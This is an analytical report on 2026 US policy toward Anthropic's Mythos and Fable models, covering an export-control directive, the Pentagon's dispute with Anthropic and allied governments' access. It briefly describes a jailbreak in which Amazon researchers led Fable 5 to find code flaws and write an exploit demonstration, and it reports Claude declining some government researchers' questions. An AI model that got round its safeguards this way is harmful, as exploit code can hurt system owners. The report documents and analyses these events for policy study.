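The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, that is, to get around its safeguards with carefully chosen prompts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Officials had good reason to take Amazon's warning seriously because its cloud business was one of the first Glasswing partners.

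Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believes Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the danger. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

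Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

AISLE had made much the same argument against Anthropic in April. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic's case for Mythos rested on difficult exploits, and Amazon's technique apparently unlocked only easy ones. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Officials did not have the full results when they sent the letter.

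The directive's legal basis was new. A directive of this kind normally tells a company that it needs a licence to ship certain goods to certain buyers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

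Mayer Brown accepted that the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using such a concern to require licences for every foreigner in the world. A legal technology company that had been using Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### Who got the models back

News reports differ on how restricted Mythos 5 remained, partly because they describe different days and partly because permission to supply a model is not the same as access to it.

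On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

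Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5 only for the approved American organisations, and that it was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Headlines about the end of the controls nevertheless gave the impression that all former users had the model back. In a brief update on 1 July, Anthropic announced that access to both models "is now restored", but did not specify for whom. Foreign partners may therefore have waited longer than American ones, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them. Semafor reports that American officials thought some partners were too close to China, which is one possible reason.

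The general public never had access to Mythos 5, but Glasswing's existing members received later models. Anthropic later reorganised the programme into three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1, and moved existing members into one of them (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for releasing future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,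 called the settlement a "fragile truce".

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said this was not the best process. The executive order had been in force for less than a month, and its testing scheme was not yet due. Developers could still legally refuse such a request, but they had just seen that the Commerce Department could act against a company that displeased it.

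### Would this have happened without Mythos?

The administration may have begun some of this work before April. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the cyber director's office was drawing up a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI systems that federal, state and local governments planned to use. One of Axios' two sources said the work had started before Mythos, but a single anonymous source is thin evidence. The framework was about what governments buy, whereas Executive Order 14409 is about what developers release, so an early start on the framework doesn't show that the order was already on its way, as is sometimes assumed. The two may still share some ideas, since the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

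The idea of testing models before release also predated Mythos. CAISI's first agreements dated from 2024, and the Congressional Research Service finds that several tasks in the new order resemble parts of the Biden order that Trump had cancelled. Mythos made the idea acceptable to people who had rejected it 15 months earlier.

The timing supports this. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had been working with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. That puts the start at about 21 April, four days after Amodei met Wiles and Bessent. The order's narrow focus on hacking also supports this, because officials starting from a general concern about AI would probably have included biological weapons, as Biden's order did.

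The clearinghouse is probably the most direct result, because the shortage of people to repair software became much more urgent once a model could find thousands of serious flaws. The CAISI agreements are harder to judge, because four weeks is a short time to negotiate with three large companies. The talks may well have begun before the announcement and finished sooner because of it.

The 12 June directive had a different immediate cause, Amazon's report. But officials would probably not have reacted so strongly to a jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot. The government had not restricted GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale and could do much of what Mythos could, though not its most difficult exploits. Reputation partly explains the difference. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that models of this class were dangerous, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said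 the company was reaping what it had sown.

If Anthropic had kept quiet, another company would probably have caused similar alarm before long. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that it too was withholding a model with strong hacking abilities. The order might then have come a few months later in much the same form.

### Too much or too little?

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the directive "baffling" because it was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting close allies off from Anthropic's models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the directive as a serious step towards political control of computing. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because no company knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

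The government's best defence is that it had to decide quickly. Officials had a warning from a competent company about the most capable hacking model the public could use. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, criminals might have used it over the weekend. A pause of a few days while CAISI compared Fable 5 with other models would have been reasonable. The Commerce Department instead kept Fable 5 off for 18 days, and a spokesman presented the first two weeks as evidence of how fast it had worked.

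The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. As written, it barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable 5 but not an American criminal. It paused the model for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish its users by nationality. Officials based the restriction on nationality because export law was the authority they had.

Other critics thought the executive order was too weak. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat wrote in Just Security that it "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead", because companies could ignore it. On 10 June Amodei himself called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, covering biological weapons and loss of control of AI systems as well as hacking. Schneier and Lie had asked in April for independent audits and compulsory disclosure of figures such as error rates. They objected to a private company deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure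 to defend first. The order gives the government a say in that choice only if the company agrees.

The order's weakness seems the more serious fault, and it helps explain the directive. The government took 56 days to sign a voluntary scheme, but it restricted Fable 5 within three days of the model's release because one cabinet secretary could do that with a letter. It had no intermediate powers, such as demanding the evidence, ordering a repair by a certain date, or suspending one feature. A longer review before release might not have helped, since government testers had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks and Amazon's researchers still found their technique. The new order contained no procedure for problems discovered after a model is on sale.

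## How do armed forces respond to AI capabilities held by others?

When a company announces a powerful new model, a civilian regulator mainly has to decide whether to restrict it. Armed forces and intelligence services want to use the model, but they usually buy things slowly, and they also have to protect their networks from anyone else who gets a similar one.

Sasha Baker, who heads national security policy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, described what armed forces want from AI in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from the Freeman Spogli Institute in the summer of 2026. Some of the work is clerical, such as managing health care, supplies and personnel files for the roughly three million people in the US military. AI could also help commanders who have more battlefield data than they can read.

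Tarun Chhabra, who has the same job at Anthropic, put the American lead over the best Chinese models at six to nine months, and Baker put it at about six. If they are right, once a new American model can find a flaw, the US military has roughly half a year to fix it before a Chinese model can find it too.

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of defences against small drones, a threat American officers had been watching in Ukraine for years. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth told the services not to repeat safety reviews of the same system for the same use. He also wanted officials to approve tested systems for use on military networks within days or weeks.

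### Why some forces adopt innovations and others don't

In the 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why some armed forces take up a major innovation and others don't. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory has two variables. Financial intensity is how much money the innovation takes, which depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian buyers help pay for the underlying technology. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change how it works. Horowitz expects it to be higher in forces that spend heavily on experiments, are fairly young and define their main task broadly.

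Nuclear weapons were very expensive but did not require armies to reorganise much, so money was the main obstacle. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, generally did not adopt it. Aircraft carriers require both money and a navy willing to rebuild itself around aircraft, and few navies have managed it. A force that can't adopt an innovation can try to counter it or ally with a country that has it.

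Frontier AI looks cheap by this standard, because the developer recovers the cost of training from millions of customers and an army pays only for what it uses. The theory therefore predicts that many forces will get good models, and that those willing to retrain staff and rewrite procedures will gain far more than those that only hand out accounts. A small, young force might do better than a large one. But according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI could favour states able to use it on a large scale, which would help the great powers.

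A US Government Accountability Office report published on 14 October gives some support to the idea that organisation matters more than money. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way. But the office that teaches staff the guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The vacancies may be partly deliberate, though, because the Pentagon told the auditors it was unlikely to fill them and Hegseth has often dismissed calls for caution.

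The theory leaves out a problem with buying AI as a service. An army that can afford a frontier model and reorganise itself to use it still needs the developer's permission, whereas a navy that paid for an aircraft carrier could keep it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. They could not agree, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This went further than cancelling a contract because it also let the Pentagon tell its other suppliers to stop using Claude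 in their Pentagon work.

Five weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was soon using it. Two people told Axios' *Scoop* this, and one said other parts of the Pentagon were using the model too. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it, but most organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

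The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because engineers checking their own network lose little if a model refuses a request or the company withdraws it, whereas a commander who depends on it during an operation could lose soldiers. But months after Hegseth's decision, the host of the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast cited reports that the US military was using Claude in current conflicts as part of the Maven Smart System, an AI platform. That is much closer to the use the Pentagon said it was worried about, and Claude and Mythos were apparently too useful to give up quickly.

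Anthropic challenged the two designations, which were made under different laws, in separate courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon had misused one of the laws and had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", even one with no hostile intent.

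According to Steptoe, the judges in Washington were persuaded by evidence that Claude had declined to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency, and that Anthropic had objected that its terms of use ruled out a possible Pentagon operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still thought Anthropic had enough influence over the model, because the company had trained it and could in theory send updates. In mid-November Anthropic was still contesting the decision.

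This reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon had a good argument for turning down a contract that let a company rule out lawful missions, but a weaker one for making other contractors drop the product too, because it could have bought a different model for those missions. The court still accepted that no milder measure would have been enough.

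### What Mythos found in classified systems

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. If Warner reported the conversation accurately, Rudd knew what Mythos could do to American networks within about nine weeks of its announcement.

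Nobody in government has publicly confirmed that account. An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower one, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. Mythos found some flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that neither the identity of the systems nor the extent of any break-in is public.

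Warner's remark spread widely after The Economist quoted it, and some people on social media turned it into a report that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned against taking the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted not saying so, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

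The test conditions matter a great deal because many classified networks have no connection to the internet. A real attacker would first have to find a way in, while testers may start inside. "Almost all" could mean almost all the systems in the country or almost all of the few the testers tried. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of new models before release, and a frightening example supported that argument.

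That month, more than 100 security specialists asked the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They gave another reason for caution, writing that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, the military could not protect itself just by controlling who used Mythos. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommends dividing networks into isolated sections and improving the detection of intruders, because old and custom-built systems take a long time to replace. This advice would be sensible even if only the official's narrower account is true.

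### The national security memorandum of 5 June

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) three days after Executive Order 14409, which was mostly about what developers release to others. The memorandum is about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies get AI for themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives them 90 or 120 days for most of the work.

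| Deadline in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on AI in national security systems, and a classified annex |
| 3 September | Plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI |
| 3 October | Change buying procedures so that the newest models from several companies arrive quickly |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology from theft and distillation |
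| 3 October | Start work on a reserve of outside AI experts, and develop a training course |

The instruction on buying procedures refers to a "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. An office worker with a subscription might therefore have a better model than an intelligence analyst.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. No one may make a major change to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the army uses a model that runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer could still switch it off, even after promising in a contract not to. The army could remove that power altogether only by possessing the model. Even then, as the judges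 in the Anthropic case pointed out, the model might refuse an order because of how the developer had trained it.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Trump didn't name Anthropic, but the description fits the Pentagon's complaints about it. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year for purposes such as testing or other essential work, and an arrangement like the NSA's use of Mythos might qualify.

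Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told Just Security that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as it can get but fears any limits that companies build into it. Just Security points out that a week later the US government made Anthropic treat allied governments in a way that the memorandum says no supplier should be able to treat the United States.

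### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of many new designs, but it does not ban such weapons.

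Trump's deadline for a new version was 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December.

The definition of an autonomous weapon has become harder to apply as software does more of the work before a strike. For example, a program could combine images from hundreds of drones, pick out 60 vehicles and rank them for attack, and an officer could approve all 60 in ten minutes. The weapons that hit the vehicles might not count as autonomous because a human approved each target, even though the software did nearly all the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat this kind of software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

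The wording would also matter to Anthropic, which refuses to help develop autonomous weapons and so has to know what counts as one. If targeting software counted as a weapon, Anthropic's condition would cover many more military uses of Claude.

Congress's annual defence bill includes provisions that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would involve.

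### What other armies learn from Ukraine

Armed forces learn of many AI-enabled weapons by watching other countries fight. This is easier than learning of a new model inside a company, because anyone who recovers a crashed drone can see which chips it contains. Russia's Lancet attack drones, for example, carry small Nvidia computers that help them recognise a target near the end of their flight.

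Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars could make a war between great powers more likely, because fighting speeds up the development and spread of military AI and this leads great powers into an arms race.

Armed forces have good evidence that fighting speeds up the development of military AI. Both sides in Ukraine have worked on AI-assisted targeting and on drones that need less human control, and they have cut development time for new systems from years to months. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister. The figure counts every target the software detected, whether or not it was hit.

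Drone technology has spread. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia has used Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, and Iran has applied lessons from their use to weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Armed forces elsewhere have spent more on autonomous weapons and defences against them.

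It is much less certain that this makes war more likely. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that if leaders think AI favours the attacker, they may want to strike before a rival does. Faster weapons could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Past arms races were most dangerous between countries that were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

Cheap drones in Ukraine have made massed tank attacks very expensive, so the technology may favour the defender, which would make war less attractive. The defence analyst Paul Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term, because military spending on AI falls far short of the abnormal growth in spending that marks a real one. Arms races also don't reliably end in war. For these reasons, Kempkey and colleagues call the added risk of great-power war only "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", though they consider the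 faster spread of military AI close to certain.

Their evidence is mostly about small programs that recognise objects in pictures, which are very different from a frontier model like Mythos. A general can watch a video of a drone destroying a tank, but a model that finds flaws in an enemy's network may never produce anything so visible. Frontier AI may therefore create less of this kind of demand, even if it matters more.

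### A new American command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the American services. The Pentagon rarely creates such commands, and the last was Space Command in 2019. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* places the decision in the context of the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties.

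The war in Ukraine probably influenced the decision, but it is hard to say how much. Hegseth talked about cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing, which would have made small drones attractive without the war. Competition with China also made them more attractive. The Pentagon had already taken smaller steps. Hegseth ordered the services to equip troops with American-made drones in July 2025, and a year later created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

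*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable that the project's leaders set on 30 November. They want to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Even if the Pentagon meets every deadline, the command will start work more than five and a half years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

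The plan is largely an attempt to build what Horowitz calls organisational capital. The services are to create career fields for robotics specialists, and the new command will work mainly on drones, whereas older commands have many other tasks. Hegseth named the project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers beat a larger French army with the longbow. He called the longbow a new technology, but English archers had used it at Crécy almost 70 years earlier. It was effective partly because they had trained with it for years, and the French could not have matched them just by buying bows. Vincent adds that France eventually won the war.

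Congress has to pass a law before the Pentagon can create a full combatant command. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't, Hegseth can delegate existing powers.

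## What do allied governments and large firms do when they lack access?

Most governments outside the United States learned of Claude Mythos when Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and hardly any of them could use it. By early June, several had access or had been promised it. Then the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Allied governments that had worried in April about lacking access now also had to worry that the United States could take it away.

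### How banks and software companies heard

A bank's knowledge of Mythos in April depended largely on its nationality. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, so it could run the model on its own software. Narcity's *Minister meeting with Anthropic over Mythos AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the US treasury secretary called in the major Wall Street banks to discuss the danger. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were reportedly evaluating the model too, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

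Banks elsewhere had to rely mostly on the press and their regulators. In mid-April the American head of a European bank had only the promise of a briefing (PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*). The Bank of Canada met the country's large lenders within a week of the announcement (The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026)). In April, Canada's banking regulator emailed technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers, warning that they might have less time to find and fix flaws. The email became public only because Reuters requested it under access-to-information law (GDN Online). A Canadian risk officer could therefore know in April that there was a problem but, unlike JPMorgan's engineers, couldn't find out which of the bank's programs had it.

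Some software companies outside Glasswing mattered as much to other people's security as those inside it. Infosys, an Indian firm, runs the country's service-tax platform and makes Finacle, which banks in several countries use. Tata Consultancy Services manages India's passport system (Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS join India's Mythos AI risk assessment*). By late May both companies were testing their software for weaknesses Mythos might exploit, and Infosys was preparing patches for Finacle, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). It isn't clear whether they used Mythos itself. A week later, MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) reported that India's big software firms were not among the organisations Anthropic had admitted.

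Within ten days of the announcement, the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company had all pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos so they could test their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). They had to ask for themselves because the Indian government said it would negotiate about critical infrastructure but would not represent private companies.

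### Asking for access in the spring

On 4 May the finance ministers of the euro area discussed Mythos in Brussels. Carlos Cuerpo, Spain's economy minister, wanted European companies to have access to the model so they could protect themselves, and suggested using the EU's AI Act to help. According to The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences*, officials at the meeting complained that Europeans were judging the risk from rumours. Anthropic had published a long technical account in April, but nobody could tell from it whether a Spanish payment system was in danger.

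The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, arranged calls with their chief risk officers and began collecting information on how they were preparing. It could pass on warnings and exchange information with the banks, but it had no model to give them.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, seemed to take the opposite view from the ministers. In April it warned that the "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of models like Mythos would be a risk to the whole financial system. Unknown flaws might come to light in nearly all software at once, and attackers would use AI to exploit them immediately. Bloomberg's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk* presents this as a warning against giving banks quick and easy access. The Next Web adds that banks' security teams might not cope with everything the model found.

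The concern about security teams is reasonable. Open-source maintainers were already falling behind on the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, and banks run a lot of old software that is hard to change. But in the remarks Bloomberg quotes, FINMA is talking about attackers exploiting a model that anyone can get, which is very different from 20 supervised banks testing their own systems. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted "all relevant institutions" to have access but also wanted to prevent misuse, so he and FINMA may not have disagreed much.

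Anthropic could not decide alone who got access to Mythos. The White House opposed its plan to admit about 70 more organisations, arguing that the model was easy to misuse and that the facilities and monitoring for so many users did not yet exist. This objection had some weight, because unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its limited launch. Meanwhile, American agencies were using the model themselves.

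In May, OpenAI offered its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission, businesses and governments, when the Commission had already held four or five meetings with Anthropic without result (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Even the ordinary GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos at general hacking, so European officials were less helpless than much of the coverage suggested.

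Britain had better access from the start. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and some British financial institutions had access by the beginning of June. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, told Schaefer that Anthropic probably wanted good testers who wouldn't leak, and that UK AISI had a track record while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity". That is plausible, because UK AISI got the model even though it had no legal power over Anthropic and the AI Office was about to acquire some. But Britain also has unusually close intelligence ties with the United States, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which advantage mattered more.

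At the end of May, after European Commission officials flew to San Francisco, Anthropic offered Mythos access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though the two sides still had to agree on terms (The Next Web, *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*). On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was adding 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Reevely and Osman (2026), *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*). India had been asking Anthropic and the US government for "equitable" access since April, and fewer than ten Indian organisations got access.

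### Asking for exemptions in June

Ten days later the directive barred all of these foreign users from Mythos 5. They included the people for whom Anthropic had widened the programme, whom Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as cyber defenders from international partners. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals and researchers had also lost access to Fable 5.

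*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Starmer's spokesman denied to Politico that Britain had made any such request, according to a Russian summary of the coverage (vc.ru, *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*). British officials probably did raise the idea, perhaps informally, given how many reports describe the lobbying.

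An American official said it would be illogical to exempt even G7 allies. That is reasonable if the worry was Amazon's jailbreak, because the technique would work just as well for a user in an allied country. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the administration wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them, and had not set out to target Britain or Europe. If so, the nationality rule was a way to get the models withdrawn.

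The other allies asked for less, at least in public. The Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". EU and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but the Americans made no commitments, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). At the G7 summit in France, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models (DW). Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

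No ally won separate treatment. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, it did so for every country at once.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version and more than three months after the offer. It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The June shutdown explains part of the difference, but Anthropic and the Commission had also spent months arguing over what the access would cover. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Britain had early access to an earlier model, but an insider said UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

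The AI Act may have helped ENISA a little. In May the Commission said it would use its new enforcement powers to get Mythos if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The prospect of those powers may have encouraged Anthropic's offer or hurried the talks on terms. The powers themselves did not force the offer, because they began only on 2 August, two months after it was made.

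### Hardening defences

Governments and companies could repair their own systems without anyone's permission. In April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, asked the banks' association to organise a joint response to threats from Mythos. The government told its computer emergency response team and the agency that protects critical infrastructure to act quickly on power grids, telecoms and banking (Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns*).

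The European Commission set out the EU's main response on 7 July in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission tells operators of important infrastructure to install patches faster and to start looking for flaws with models they can already get, including open-source ones. It also plans a pilot scheme in which companies and public bodies sponsor the maintainers of important open-source software by lending them skilled people or AI tools. This directly addresses the shortage that the Glasswing results exposed, but sponsorship is voluntary. The plan relies mostly on existing EU laws, one of which, on the security of products containing software, does not fully apply until December 2027.

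In August the board chair of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, said the regulator had made banks directly responsible for reducing the risk from cyber attacks. The chair also reported that attacks on the institutions FINMA supervises had risen by about a third (Swissinfo's *Swiss financial regulator warns over rising cyber attacks and AI risks*). The figure doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI.

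Firms without Mythos could also get some of its benefits indirectly. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's defensive abilities through other security companies. It also set aside $35 million in usage credits for people repairing open-source software (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)).

Hardening its systems is probably the best use of an excluded government's first few months. AISLE's tests suggested that cheaper models can find many of the same flaws as the strongest ones, and a patched system is safer whichever country's model the attacker has. But a bank that hardens its systems this way still won't know which unusual exploits only the strongest model would discover.

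### Building national models

The June shutdown prompted many speeches about sovereign AI, and France also announced purchases. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that civil servants would get a tool built on models from Mistral, a Paris company and the EU's only large AI developer, and that the domestic intelligence service had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American firm Palantir. Both decisions must have been in preparation before 12 June, since a ministry needs more than four days to choose a supplier. Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force (Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

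The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (June 2026) sets out a broader programme. The council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, and it wants rules that make it easier to switch suppliers. It would reserve part of Europe's publicly funded computing power for frontier research, and it warns that new data centres in France will do little for independence if American companies rent most of them. It also sees a chance to recruit the many foreign researchers at American labs, whom the directive had just locked out of their own employers' models. Recruitment may be the cheapest of these proposals, though the note gives no costs. The council admits that few jobs in France offer work on frontier models.

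The figures below cover commitments, which are easier to compare than speeches. They come from Chandler, the European Commission, Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), and aicentral's newsletter article *Sovereign Compute*.

| Commitment | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British Sovereign AI Unit, £500 million | April | Announced before the shutdown |
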